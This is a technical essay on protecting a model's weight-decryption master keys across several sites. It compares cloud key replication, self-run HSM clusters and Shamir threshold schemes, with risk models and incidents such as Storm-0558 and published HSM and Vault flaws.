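AWS replaces the domain key every day and re-encrypts the master keys with the new one. An HSM that has left the group therefore can't decrypt copies made after the next replacement. As with rewrapping a data key, this does not protect a master key once a thief has both an old domain key and a copy of the master key encrypted with it.

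### Amazon's copies have separate policies

When a customer copies a master key to another region, AWS keeps the key material, key ID and rotation settings the same in both. Each region has its own key policy and its own setting for enabling or disabling the key. AWS's *Controlling access to multi-Region keys* notes that the console displays the original policy when an administrator creates a copy, so the policies may start out identical and later differ.

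Suppose the example company has a copy of its master key at each of its three sites when it withdraws the flawed version 12 of its loading program. An administrator removes that version from the policies at sites A and B but forgets site C, where an attacker can still use it to steal the data key. Disabling the master key at A would not stop the attacker, because the copies at B and C would keep working. The company should make such changes with a script that updates all three policies, reads them back and compares them.

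Separate policies do have one advantage for availability. If an administrator makes a mistake that locks out every server, it affects only one site.

AWS synchronises the shared settings automatically. AWS's *How multi-Region keys work* says customers cannot request or force a synchronisation, though they can check the log for an event that records it. Each copy of the key also has its own audit log, according to Barking Iguana's blog post *How to Share KMS Key Material Across Two Regions*. An investigator who reads only site A's log would miss a theft at site C.

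AWS does not allow these copies in a custom key store, an option for keeping keys in HSMs outside its shared service. A company that wants the dedicated devices RAND asks for at SL3 and above may therefore have to do without the copies. AWS recommends single-region keys for most purposes.

### Microsoft's pool of three

Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM gives each customer a pool of three partitions, which are isolated sections of larger HSMs. Each partition is in a different rack and works with a program that checks permissions inside an Intel SGX enclave. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes how the partitions come to share their keys.

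One of the three SGX programs, picked at random, creates a certificate that identifies the pool's owner. The other two connect to it, and the programs check each other's attestations before the first program sends the others the certificate and its private key. The HSM partitions then confirm that they have the same owner and use Diffie-Hellman to share a wrapping key. The SGX programs carry the messages between the partitions but cannot read them.

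If a server fails, Azure starts a replacement elsewhere and admits it in the same way, without involving the customer. This makes repairs quick, but the pool's secrecy depends on SGX attestation and on the Microsoft team that controls the code-signing key. The TEE.fail attack produced forged Intel attestations. An attacker who could do the same and had access to the pool's internal network might be able to pose as a replacement, unless Microsoft also checks that the processor is one of its own. Microsoft's claim that the service removes the trade-off between availability and control is therefore too strong.

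Microsoft copies keys, roles and access policies to all three partitions synchronously, so a change is complete only when every partition has it. But all three partitions are in one data centre, so a fire or power failure could stop them together. A customer can add a second pool in another region but not a third, so at least one site in the example would have to request its keys from a pool elsewhere.

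Changes can take up to six minutes to reach the second region. Until then, an intruder just cut off in one region could still unwrap all the company's data keys in the other. If a region fails before sending a change, the surviving region may never receive it. Microsoft lists this as possible data loss, but it is also a security problem if the lost change is a revocation, because the surviving region still accepts the revoked program.

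Audit logs are not copied along with the keys. The customer chooses where to send the logs and has to arrange any second copy separately. Microsoft's *Azure services that support multiple regions* lists replication for its log service, but someone has to switch to the second copy manually.

Each server encrypts its part of the pool's secrets with a key unique to its processor, so Azure cannot rebuild the pool if it loses all three servers. For this case, the customer has to download a security domain before the service starts. This encrypted package, which the customer's own keys protect, contains an initial backup and the credentials for rebuilding the pool. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* gives the example of four people with one key each, any two of whom can open the package. Those people can together recreate the pool, so the company should count them as key holders.

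### A cluster the company runs itself

The company can also run its own group of HSMs and copy keys between them, which is usually called cloning. On many products, the company sets the same secret on each HSM during setup, and an HSM clones its keys only to others with that secret. Someone who has the secret and an administrator's login could clone the master key to their own HSM, so the company should guard the secret as carefully as the key.

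Azure Cloud HSM is a rented version of this arrangement. Microsoft's *FAQ about Azure Cloud HSM* describes it as managed by the customer and used by only that customer. Microsoft says the service automatically synchronises cryptographic data across three HSMs. But the rules about which server may have which key are in the customer's own KMS software, so the customer's engineers have to replicate those rules themselves.

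The customer also has to set up logging. Microsoft's sample commands set up log storage with an option that keeps all copies in one data centre. A company that followed the sample could lose its HSMs and its logs in the same fire.

| | AWS multi-region key | Azure Managed HSM | Cluster run by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service copies | The key, its ID and rotation settings | Keys, roles and access policies | Keys |
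| How quickly | Periodically, and the customer cannot force it | Immediately within the pool, and within six minutes to a second region | Depends on the product |
| Access policy | Separate in each region | Travels with the key | The company copies it |
| Audit log | Separate in each region | The customer arranges any copies | The company arranges any copies |
| Who admits a new HSM | A quorum of AWS operators | Microsoft's signed software | The company's administrators |

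### Active-active or active-standby

In an active-active system, every key holder answers requests, while in an active-standby system, one answers and another waits to take over. The example company benefits from having a working key holder at each site, because servers can then restart even if the links between sites are down. It doesn't need several active HSMs for speed, since one can release the keys for a whole site in about two seconds.

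Engineers also notice quickly when an active HSM stops working, whereas a standby may be broken for months before anyone tries to use it. But a standby has a security advantage because the company can keep it disconnected, so attackers can reach one fewer machine.

Unwrapping a data key changes nothing in the KMS, so replicas can do it without coordinating. Policy changes do need coordination, because two administrators might make conflicting edits at different sites. The company could let every replica unwrap keys but only one accept policy changes. That replica would send the others a signed policy with a version number that increases with every change, and they would reject any policy with a lower number than their current one.

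If the replica that accepts changes fails, servers can still restart, but new approvals wait until another replica takes over. Revocations shouldn't have to wait, so staff at any site should be able to remove a permission locally, and the next policy update must not restore it by accident.

### What a third replica adds

An HSM that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. If three HSMs fail independently, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The key service would then be down for about 0.03 seconds a year.

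HSMs in the same system rarely fail independently. A faulty firmware update, an expired certificate or a wrong policy edit can stop all of them. If a share *s* of each HSM's downtime *u* comes from such common causes, the downtime of *n* replicas is roughly *su* + ((1 − *s*)*u*)ⁿ. When a tenth of the downtime is shared, three replicas reach only about 99.99%:

| Replicas | No shared downtime | 1% shared | 10% shared |
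|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| Two | 32 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Three | 0.03 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 53 minutes |

If 10% of each HSM's downtime comes from causes shared with the others, adding a third replica prevents about 26 seconds of downtime a year. Reducing that share to 1% prevents about 47 minutes. The company should therefore work on avoiding common causes before it buys more HSMs. For example, it can install each update at one site and wait a day before installing it at the next. A third replica is still useful during maintenance, when one HSM is out of service and another might fail.

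The 10% figure is an assumption, but Microsoft's service-level agreement is broadly consistent with it. Microsoft's *Enable multi-region replication on Azure Key Vault Managed HSM* gives a combined service-level agreement of 99.99% for two pools. The pools have six partitions between them, and if each were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, all six would almost never be down together. The agreement is a commercial commitment and probably cautious, so it does not show how often the pools actually fail.

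The effect on the example company depends on when an outage happens. With 86 restarts a day, 53 minutes without keys would delay about three server groups, and 8.8 hours would delay about 31. Even 31 delays are tolerable if they are spread over a year. An outage just after a power cut is more serious, so the company should test that its HSMs and KMS start correctly before the servers request their keys.

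### Keys for sites without a direct link

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes replication between sites harder. It requires all systems with direct access to the weights to be in weight enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Enclaves must not have direct network links between them. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by a courier.

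A wider SL5 network can connect the example company's sites but has no connection to the outside world. Suppose the company therefore runs its model only for its own researchers, with one enclave at each of its three sites.

The 2 TB checkpoint has to be carried on a drive, which averages 185 megabits per second if the courier takes one day. A master key is small enough to pass through the capped link, so the bandwidth limit does not protect it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the protected data is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it is not.

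The company could still copy one master key to all three enclaves. The draft bans direct links, so it appears to allow small messages through the wider network, and a proxy could carry them as it does at AWS. But the company can avoid moving the master key at all. Each enclave can generate its own master key, along with a key pair whose private half stays in its HSMs. Site A would then send a new checkpoint to site B like this:

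1. Site A encrypts the checkpoint for B with a new data key and signs the manifest.
2. Site A's HSM encrypts that data key with B's public key.
3. A courier takes the encrypted checkpoint, the manifest and the encrypted data key to B.
4. Site B's HSM decrypts the data key and wraps it with B's own master key.

A thief who steals the drive cannot read it without B's HSM. But if an intruder had replaced B's public key with his own, he could open the drive. Two people should therefore carry the public keys between sites in person when they set up the system, and check that each HSM has the right ones.

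With this arrangement, the company still has its weights after a fire at site A, because B and C have their own copies and keys. But if A's HSMs fail, B's HSMs cannot unwrap A's data keys, so each enclave needs at least two HSMs, or six in total, and preferably a spare in the same building. One power failure can stop both HSMs in an enclave, but this matters less here because the same failure also stops the servers that need them.

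Policy changes are small but urgent. A signed notice withdrawing a vulnerable program is a few hundred bytes and could cross the wider network in well under a second. If it went by courier, an attacker could keep using the program at the other two sites for a day.

However, the network may be down when the company needs it. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on every connection between facilities. This protects the traffic if one supplier's product has a flaw, but the connection works only when both encryptors do. If each is available 99.9% of the time, the connection is down for about 17.5 hours a year. The draft leaves open both redundancy for such encryptors and whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

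Staff at each site should therefore be able to withdraw a program after a phone call from another site. A false call could stop servers from restarting, but it could not release a key.

New checkpoints will also reach the sites on different days. If the company makes version 9 the minimum everywhere as soon as site A has it, the server groups at B and C cannot restart until their drives arrive. Each site should raise its own minimum only after it has checked the new files and loaded them on one server group.

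The company also needs to compare the KMS logs from all three sites. Each site handles about 29 key requests a day, so at 1 kilobyte per entry its daily log is about 29 kilobytes, well under the bandwidth limit. But an intruder could hide a 32-byte key in a log of that size, so the log should have a fixed format without free text, and a separate system should check each entry before it leaves the enclave.

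## How each added key holder enlarges the attack surface

A replica of the master key lets servers start when another HSM fails, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the key. The HSM there is usually better protected than the networks, people and procedures the company needs around it, and a thief who gains control of one of these may not need to attack the HSM at all.

### What comes with one more HSM

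Suppose the example company has one HSM at site A and adds a replica at site B. It also takes on everything in this table:

| Addition | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|
| Synchronisation channel | Pose as the new HSM during the copy, or hold back a policy change |
| Enrolment procedure | Enrol his own HSM and receive the master key like any other member |
| Site | Break in, or bribe someone who has access to the building |
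| Administrators | Take over one of their accounts |
| Spare parts | Tamper with a spare HSM and wait for the company to install it |
| Firmware updates | Exploit a known flaw on the replica that the company updates last |
| Backups | Steal the replica's backup cards and their PINs |

Enrolment needs particular care because the existing HSMs keep working normally after an attacker adds his own. The company should regularly compare the list of enrolled HSMs with the devices in its racks. If a replica runs in a TEE instead of an HSM, its site must also guard against the cheap memory attacks described earlier.

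In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues ask for entrance vestibules that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person, and for shielded racks around the systems that process the weights. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected area without an escort, and even they have to work in pairs. Keeping two such people on duty around the clock takes about nine employees per site, each working 40 hours a week, or 27 for three sites. The company has to vet every one of these employees, any of whom an attacker can try to recruit.

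If an update fixes a flaw that exposes keys, the earlier advice to update one site at a time, a day apart, leaves the last of three sites vulnerable for two extra days. The company can instead update one HSM, disconnect the other two and let the updated one serve all three sites. A single HSM can easily handle 86 requests a day, though the company has no spare during those two days.

### A simple model of theft

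Suppose each HSM, together with everything around it, has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing the master key to a thief. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* holders loses the key in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Some causes affect every holder at once, such as a flaw in firmware that they all run. If a tenth of the risk is of this kind, the chance becomes 1 − 0.999 × 0.991ⁿ. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to accidents that destroy a key, again with a 1% chance per holder:

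| Holders | Theft, no shared risk | Theft, a tenth of the risk shared | Accidental loss of every copy, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Two | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Three | 2.97% | 2.77% | 0.10% |
| Five | 4.90% | 4.52% | 0.10% |

The second copy raises the risk of theft by about 0.9 percentage points and lowers the risk of permanent loss by about the same amount. The third adds nearly as much theft risk as the second but hardly changes the risk of loss. A company that wants a third copy therefore needs a reason other than preventing loss, such as letting each site restart on its own.

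Shared causes of failure make outages worse, but in this model they slightly reduce the chance of theft. A thief needs only one copy of the key, so a flaw that opens all three HSMs is no more useful to him than a flaw that opens one. Identical HSMs run the same firmware and share most of its software flaws. If all the risk came from firmware, three replicas would be no riskier than one. Most of the added risk therefore comes from the replicas' separate sites, staff and procedures.

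A shared flaw makes recovery harder. If thieves break into one HSM through its firmware, the company can't safely switch to the other two, because the same attack works on them.

### Where the model misleads

The model assumes that theft strikes each site at random, but attackers look for the weakest holder. Suppose site C is a rented building with a 5% risk, while A and B stay at 1%. With no shared risk, the total is 6.9%. Halving the risk at A lowers the total only to 6.4%, while halving it at C lowers the total to 4.4%. An attacker who can compare the three sites would probably ignore A and B.

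Attackers can also wait for a lapse in security. Suppose each site has one, such as a late update or a broken camera, on 5% of days. A company with one site is then exposed on about 18 days a year, while a company with three has a lapse at at least one site on about 52 days.

Nobody knows these risks precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%. RAND's estimates of how feasible each type of attack is for each class of attacker are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The model is useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, but it can't predict how often a real company will lose its key.

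### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs an attack by a group that had stolen a signing key Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used such keys to sign tokens, which mail servers accept as proof that a user has logged in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens.

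Two mistakes made the theft much more damaging. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but the business mail system accepted it too. Microsoft (2023) explained that developers had wrongly assumed a software library performed the complete check. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021. It changed these keys by hand, but stopped that year to protect availability after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, which left the old key valid for two more years.

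Nobody has established how or when the group obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft said the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Microsoft later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct its public account until March 2024. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and the leading one is still that operational errors let the key leave its secure environment and the group then reached the key through an engineer's compromised account.

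If Microsoft's hypothesis is correct, the thieves used a copy of the key stored somewhere that nobody had counted as a key holder. The case therefore does not show that more replicas led to the theft. The example company should turn off crash dumps on every machine that handles unencrypted keys and include debugging systems when it counts copies.

The use of a stolen master key would be harder to detect than the use of Microsoft's stolen signing key. The group had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, and the State Department noticed the unusual access because it had paid for more detailed logs. A thief with the company's master key, a wrapped data key and an encrypted checkpoint can decrypt the weights on his own machine, where the company's logs won't record it. The company also cannot make the stolen file unreadable, whereas Microsoft could stop the forgeries by rejecting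 the stolen key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping keys in isolated systems, using dedicated HSMs where feasible, and replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. Frequent replacement helps less with a master key, because a stolen master key can still decrypt every data key it ever wrapped. Limiting how much each key can decrypt is more useful. The company could use a separate master key for each model, so that a stolen key exposes only that model's checkpoints.

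Microsoft no longer had the logs it needed to find out when the theft happened. The Board advises cloud providers to keep records of access to such keys for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards, and suggests ten years for some logs. This would cost the example company almost nothing, because ten years of its KMS log would take up about 314 MB at 1 kilobyte per request.

### Flaws found in HSMs

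An HSM keeps its keys secret only if its own software is sound. In 2019, researchers at Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, reported 14 flaws in one HSM model. Their paper, *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!*, assumes that an attacker has taken over the server containing the HSM but has no login for the HSM itself.

The researchers sent the HSM many slightly corrupted requests, a method called fuzzing, focusing on commands that it accepts before login. One of the flaws they found let them run their own code on the device. They could then extract every key and alter the random-number generator so that new keys became predictable. They also installed a backdoor that survived a full firmware update.

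The HSM was certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, according to Sophos' *Researchers crack digital safe using HSM flaw* (2019). That level requires strong physical protection, but this attack used ordinary requests from the server. The manufacturer's products are usually found in major banks and large cloud providers, according to the conference abstract, Black Hat's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), so one flaw could affect many organisations.

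The manufacturer fixed the flaws, but it is unclear whether anyone had exploited them earlier or how other HSMs compare. Ledger notes that security teams seldom test HSMs because the devices are expensive and kept in secure locations, so almost no independent information about them exists. If a company finds no published flaws in an HSM it plans to buy, that may be because nobody has looked for any.

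If the example company had one of these HSMs at each of its three sites, an attacker could start from whichever of the three host servers was easiest to take over. After an attack, the company would have to replace the HSM and the master key and encrypt its checkpoints again, because the backdoor might survive a firmware update. It should also refuse second-hand HSMs as spares, because a previous owner could have installed a backdoor.

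One compromised HSM can also weaken keys the other sites use. If that HSM generates the data key for the next checkpoint, the attacker may be able to predict the key even though the other two HSMs are sound. To prevent this, the company could have two HSMs each generate a random number and derive the data key from both. The company can also reduce the risk of a break-in by letting only the KMS software contact the HSMs and blocking every command the KMS does not need.

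### Flaws found in secrets managers

A company that runs its own KMS might build it on a secrets manager, which is software that stores passwords and keys and controls who can access them. In 2025, the security firm Cyata reported 14 serious flaws in two widely used secrets managers, HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur.

Nine of the flaws were in Vault. Cyata found them by reading the source code for places where two parts of the program interpreted the same input differently. For example, one check blocked administrators from giving themselves the highest level of access, but they could get past it by typing the request slightly differently. Another flaw let a machine with a trusted certificate log in under a different machine's name. In a KMS, this could let one compromised server use another server's permissions.

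The most serious flaw had been in Vault for nine years and let an attacker run any program on the server. The attacker could then steal secrets, or delete one file to make all of Vault's stored data unreadable, even to administrators. But this first required the highest level of access, and getting that depended on stolen credentials or particular settings. Conjur was easier to attack because, according to Cyata's summary on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), an attacker could take control of a server with the default AWS setup without logging in.

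HashiCorp released fixes before Cyata published its findings, but it is unknown whether anyone else had already discovered the nine-year-old flaw. The 2025 attack worked by placing a file in Vault's plugin directory, a folder for add-on programs. In July 2026, HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-16* (2026) reported that the protection for this directory did not always apply when someone used an older setting.

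Some recent flaws affect availability instead of secrecy. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-05* (2026) describes one that let some users delete secrets they were not allowed to read or write. Replicas may not help, because a system that synchronises its copies could delete the secret from all of them. The example company should therefore keep the wrapped data key beside each checkpoint as well as in any secrets manager.

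HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026) reports another flaw, which let anyone with network access to Vault stop administrators from replacing the key shares used to unlock or recover it. The flaw exposed no secrets by itself, but an attacker who had already stolen some of those shares could have used it to prevent their replacement.

AI tools may reveal such flaws faster. HashiCorp credits the last one to a team at the Chinese company Tencent and its automated discovery engine, though it does not say how much the engine did alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.7 months in February 2026, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold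 per year instead of threefold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but AISI was unsure whether this was a new trend. AISI also judged GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Defenders can use the same tools. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a test version of its own research platform and fixed several real problems. These results do not show how well a model would attack an HSM, but companies should expect to have less time to install updates.

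### Different vendors in series and in parallel

HSMs from different manufacturers share fewer flaws, but whether this protects the key depends on how the company connects them. The SL5 draft requires two encryptors in series between facilities, so an attacker has to break both. Thiergart and colleagues take this arrangement from a US National Security Agency principle called the "Rule of Two".

Replicas work in parallel, which means that any one of them can unwrap a data key alone. If they come from two manufacturers, a flaw in either product exposes the master key. Suppose each product has a 2% chance per year of a flaw that exposes keys, and a 2% chance of a fault that stops it from working. Identical devices share all their flaws and faults, and different products share none:

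| Arrangement | Chance that a flaw exposes the secret | Chance that a fault stops the service |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical devices, in series or in parallel | 2% | 2% |
| Two different products in series | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Two different products in parallel | 3.96% | 0.04% |

Using different products in series therefore improves secrecy but reduces availability, while using them in parallel does the opposite. For example, a company that ran Vault at one site and Conjur at another, each with access to the same keys, would have been exposed to the flaws Cyata found in both products.

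Different products share some flaws. Ledger says that PKCS #11, the standard interface through which programs use HSMs, has design weaknesses that could affect several manufacturers. Products may also share code. GCVE's *OpenBao allows SQL Injection in PostgreSQL database secrets engine* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenBao, an open-source secrets manager, inherited from HashiCorp Vault. The flaw could prevent OpenBao from revoking a user's database access. A company that used OpenBao alongside Vault for independence would have had the same flaw in both.

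Diversity also makes a system harder to run. NIST warns, in guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, that the extra complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. Microsoft had this problem when its systems used different software libraries to check tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that this made it harder to check tokens correctly everywhere and complicated the repairs. A company that uses HSMs from different manufacturers might also have to mark its master key as exportable, because one manufacturer's copying method may not work with another's devices.

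For replicas, the example company should therefore use a single HSM model and install routine updates one site at a time. This protects against a faulty update without giving thieves a second product to attack.

If the company can afford more HSMs, it can add some from a second manufacturer and require both manufacturers' HSMs to recover a key. For each checkpoint, the company generates two random secrets and derives the data key from both. One manufacturer's HSM wraps the first secret, and the other's wraps the second. When a server group starts, its TEE obtains both secrets and combines them, so neither HSM handles the data key. Threshold schemes extend this to more holders and can tolerate the loss of some of them.

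With only one HSM from each manufacturer, a failure of either would stop servers from starting, so the company could buy two of each. If each HSM has an independent 1% chance per year of having its key stolen, the chance of both manufacturers' keys being stolen in the same year is about 0.04%, compared with 1.99% for two ordinary replicas. If a tenth of downtime is shared, as assumed earlier, each pair is down for about 53 minutes a year. The service needs both pairs, so it is down for about 106 minutes.

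The 0.04% figure holds only if the two pairs have separate access policies and no administrator can change both.

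## Splitting a master key among several holders

A data key that depends on two manufacturers' HSMs is much harder to steal, but servers cannot start if either manufacturer's HSMs are down. A k-of-n threshold avoids this problem by letting any k of the n holders decrypt the data key together. Suppose the example company puts one holder at each of its three sites and sets the threshold at two. Servers can still start after one holder fails, and a thief who breaks into one holder can't decrypt anything with what it stores.

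### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the standard way to divide a key. For a 2-of-3 threshold, the key is the value of a straight line at x = 0, and each holder receives the line's value at a different nonzero x. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the key, but one holder cannot because many lines pass through a single point.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Suppose the prime is 17 and the key is 11. The company picks a random slope, say 5, so the line is 11 + 5x:

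| Holder | Calculation | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, x = 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 | 16 |
| Site B, x = 2 | 11 + 10 = 21 | 4 |
| Site C, x = 3 | 11 + 15 = 26 | 9 |

To recover the key from A and B, the company doubles A's share and subtracts B's. This gives 32 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. To recover it from B and C, the company triples B's share and subtracts twice C's. This gives 12 − 18 = −6, which is also 11 modulo 17.

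Site B's share of 4 gives no information about the key by itself. A key of 0 would require a slope of 2, and a key of 1 would require a slope of 10. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the company picked the slope at random, so all the keys remain equally likely.

The modulus must be prime because recovery involves division, as the online notes *Shamir Secret Sharing* explain. Modulo 16, for example, doubling 5 and doubling 13 both give 10, so A and C could not tell which slope the company had used. A 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶, and each share is then about as long as the key. For a higher threshold, the company replaces the line with a curve that has more random coefficients, such as a parabola for a threshold of three.

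Shamir claims in his abstract that a key can survive even if accidents destroy half the shares and thieves obtain all but one of the rest. In the 2-of-3 example, a fire could destroy C's share and a thief could copy A's. The company could still rebuild the key from A's and B's shares, but the thief couldn't rebuild it from A's alone.

### The key becomes whole during recovery

Secret sharing protects the key only while the shares are separate. Some machine has to combine them before anyone can use the key, and an attacker who controls that machine can copy the reassembled key.

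*How to Share a Secret* gives the example of a device that produces a company's signature when enough executives cooperate. The device contains no secret between signatures, which is the paper's reason for not protecting it against inspection. But someone who tampers with the device could make it keep the key the next time it signs.

The example company would have to combine its shares each time a server group restarts. It could instead combine them once, when the KMS starts, and keep the master key in memory, as HashiCorp's Vault can do. The running KMS then holds the full key like any other replica, so splitting the key protects it only while the machine is off. Plain secret sharing is therefore better for keys the company rarely needs, such as backup keys.

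### Decrypting without assembling the key

In threshold decryption, each holder uses its share to compute a partial result, and the server combines these results without anyone combining the shares.

The method relies on a calculation that is hard to reverse. Raising a number to a secret power modulo a large prime is easy, but working out the power from the result is impractical for an ordinary computer. This example uses the same key and shares as before, with 11 as the private key, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. The base, 64, and the modulus, 103, are public. The powers of 64 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so the shares modulo 17 still work. The public key is 64¹¹ mod 103 = 14.

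1. The machine that encrypts the checkpoint picks a random number, 3. It computes 64³ = 9 and, from the public key, 14³ = 66.
2. It encrypts the data key with a key derived from 66. It stores the 9 beside the encrypted data key and erases the 3 and the 66.
3. When a server group starts, it sends the 9 to sites A and B, along with its attestations.
4. Site A raises 9 to the power of its share, 16, and gets 23. Site B raises 9 to the power of 4 and gets 72.
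5. The server squares A's result and divides it by B's, which gives 66. It can now decrypt the data key.

Step 5 applies the earlier recovery formula, twice A's share minus B's, in the exponent, so the server obtains 9¹¹ without learning that the key is 11. Each site must encrypt its partial result to the server's TEE, because anyone who intercepts both results can compute the same value, 66.

If site B returned a wrong number, the server would derive the wrong data key and every chunk would fail its tag check, but the server could not identify which site had caused the error. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes that let the recipient check each partial result before combining the results.

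They also single out schemes that withstand attackers who submit altered ciphertexts. The simple version above doesn't protect against this attack. A server permitted to load only version 8 could take the stored number for version 3, square it so that the sites don't recognise it, and then undo the squaring in the answer they return. The company therefore needs a scheme in which holders can detect and reject such requests.

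### Creating and refreshing the shares

If one machine creates the key and hands out the shares, that machine has seen the whole key and could keep a copy. Barbaraci and colleagues consider distributed key generation more secure, though more complex. Each site picks its own random line and tells every other site the value of that line at the other site's x. Each site then adds up the values it has:

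| Share for | A's line, 3 + 4x | B's line, 6 + 9x | C's line, 2 + 9x | Sum (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 7 | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| Site B | 11 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Site C | 15 | 16 | 12 | 9 |

These are the same shares as before. The key is 3 + 6 + 2 = 11, but each site holds only its own part of that sum. Practical protocols add checks to detect a site that sends inconsistent values.

A thief could still steal A's share this year and B's in three years. To prevent this, the sites can periodically refresh their shares by adding random lines whose value at x = 0 is zero. Suppose these lines add up to 7x. The shares change to 6, 1 and 13, but the key is still 11, so the company doesn't have to rewrap any data keys. If the thief combines A's old share with B's new one, he gets 14 instead of 11.

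We assume, as before, that each holder has an independent 1% chance per year of having its share stolen. Without refreshing the shares, the chance that thieves collect two of the three within five years is 0.70%. Refreshing them yearly lowers this to 0.15%, and monthly to about 0.01%.

Refreshing the shares works only if each site erases its old share. Two old backups from the same period would still reveal the key, as would two TEEs that an attacker can return to an earlier state. A refresh also doesn't help if the intruder is still inside a site and can read its new share, so the company should first rebuild any holder it suspects is compromised.

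### Replicas and thresholds compared

The table applies the earlier models of theft, downtime and permanent loss to a threshold scheme. As before, each holder has a 1% yearly risk of theft, a 1% yearly risk of destruction and 99.9% availability.

| Arrangement | Theft per year, none shared | Theft per year, a tenth shared | Downtime per year, none shared | Downtime per year, a tenth shared | Permanent loss per year, a tenth shared |
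|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1.00% | 1.00% | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 1.00% |
| Three replicas | 2.97% | 2.77% | 0.03 seconds | 53 minutes | 0.10% |
| 2-of-3 threshold | 0.03% | 0.12% | 95 seconds | 54 minutes | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3, every share required | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 26 hours | 25 hours | 2.77% |

If the holders fail independently, the 2-of-3 threshold is available 99.9997% of the time. This is slightly worse than three replicas, but the difference almost disappears when the holders share some causes of failure. In that case, the threshold cuts the risk of theft by a factor of about 22 compared with three replicas and adds only about a minute of downtime a year.

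Shared flaws account for about four-fifths of the remaining 0.12% risk, because a flaw that compromises two holders at once removes the protection of a threshold.

Using different manufacturers is therefore more useful for holders than it was for replicas. Suppose again that each product has a 2% chance per year of a flaw that exposes keys and a 2% chance per year of a fault that stops it. Three different products with a 2-of-3 threshold reduce each risk to about 0.12%. The company needs three manufacturers for this, because if it had only two, one would supply two holders, and a flaw in that product would expose enough shares to decrypt.

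As before, these figures also assume that no administrator can change the access policy at more than one site.

### The lost share in the IACR election

Requiring every share protects slightly better against theft than 2-of-3, but losing any one share means losing the key. *How to Share a Secret* warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had this problem in its 2025 election.

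The association used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three members of the election committee each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to take part in the count. IACR (2025) explained that this was meant to prevent any two of them from colluding to read votes or learn the result. After voting ended, two provided their decryption shares, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could count the votes.

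The association cancelled the election and ran it again from November 21 to December 20, 2025. It said it would adopt a 2-of-3 threshold and give its trustees a written procedure. heise online's *WTF* describes the new threshold as a slight weakening of security, and it does allow two trustees to collude. But the first election failed because of an honest mistake, while the association had planned for dishonest trustees.

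Members lose some time when an election is voided, but a company that lost its master key this way might have to train its model again. The example company should also detect missing shares early. If server groups restart every day and the KMS rotates between pairs of sites, the company will discover a broken holder within hours, whereas a share that someone keeps for a rare event can be missing for years before anyone notices.

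### Delay, network links and attestation

Threshold decryption takes longer than a request to a single HSM, but not by enough to matter for loading a model. Barbaraci and colleagues tested their software on groups of 7, 31 and 127 machines, within one data centre and across four regions of the world. With seven machines, the fastest schemes handled 64 requests per second before delays rose sharply. At that rate, a full restart of one of the example company's sites would take about three seconds of key requests. Spreading the machines across the world increased the delay but hardly changed how many requests they could handle. With 127 machines, they handled at most two requests per second, so a company should not add holders without a reason.

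The more serious drawback is that no site can restart alone. With replicas, site A's servers need only site A's HSM. With one share at each site, they also need a connection to B or C. If site A's outside connection is down for 8.8 hours a year, about ten group restarts have to wait. A power failure that also cuts the connection would leave all 200 groups down until the connection returns. The company could put two shares at each site, but a thief would then need to break into only one site. Caching the data key at each site would also help, but it carries the risks described earlier.

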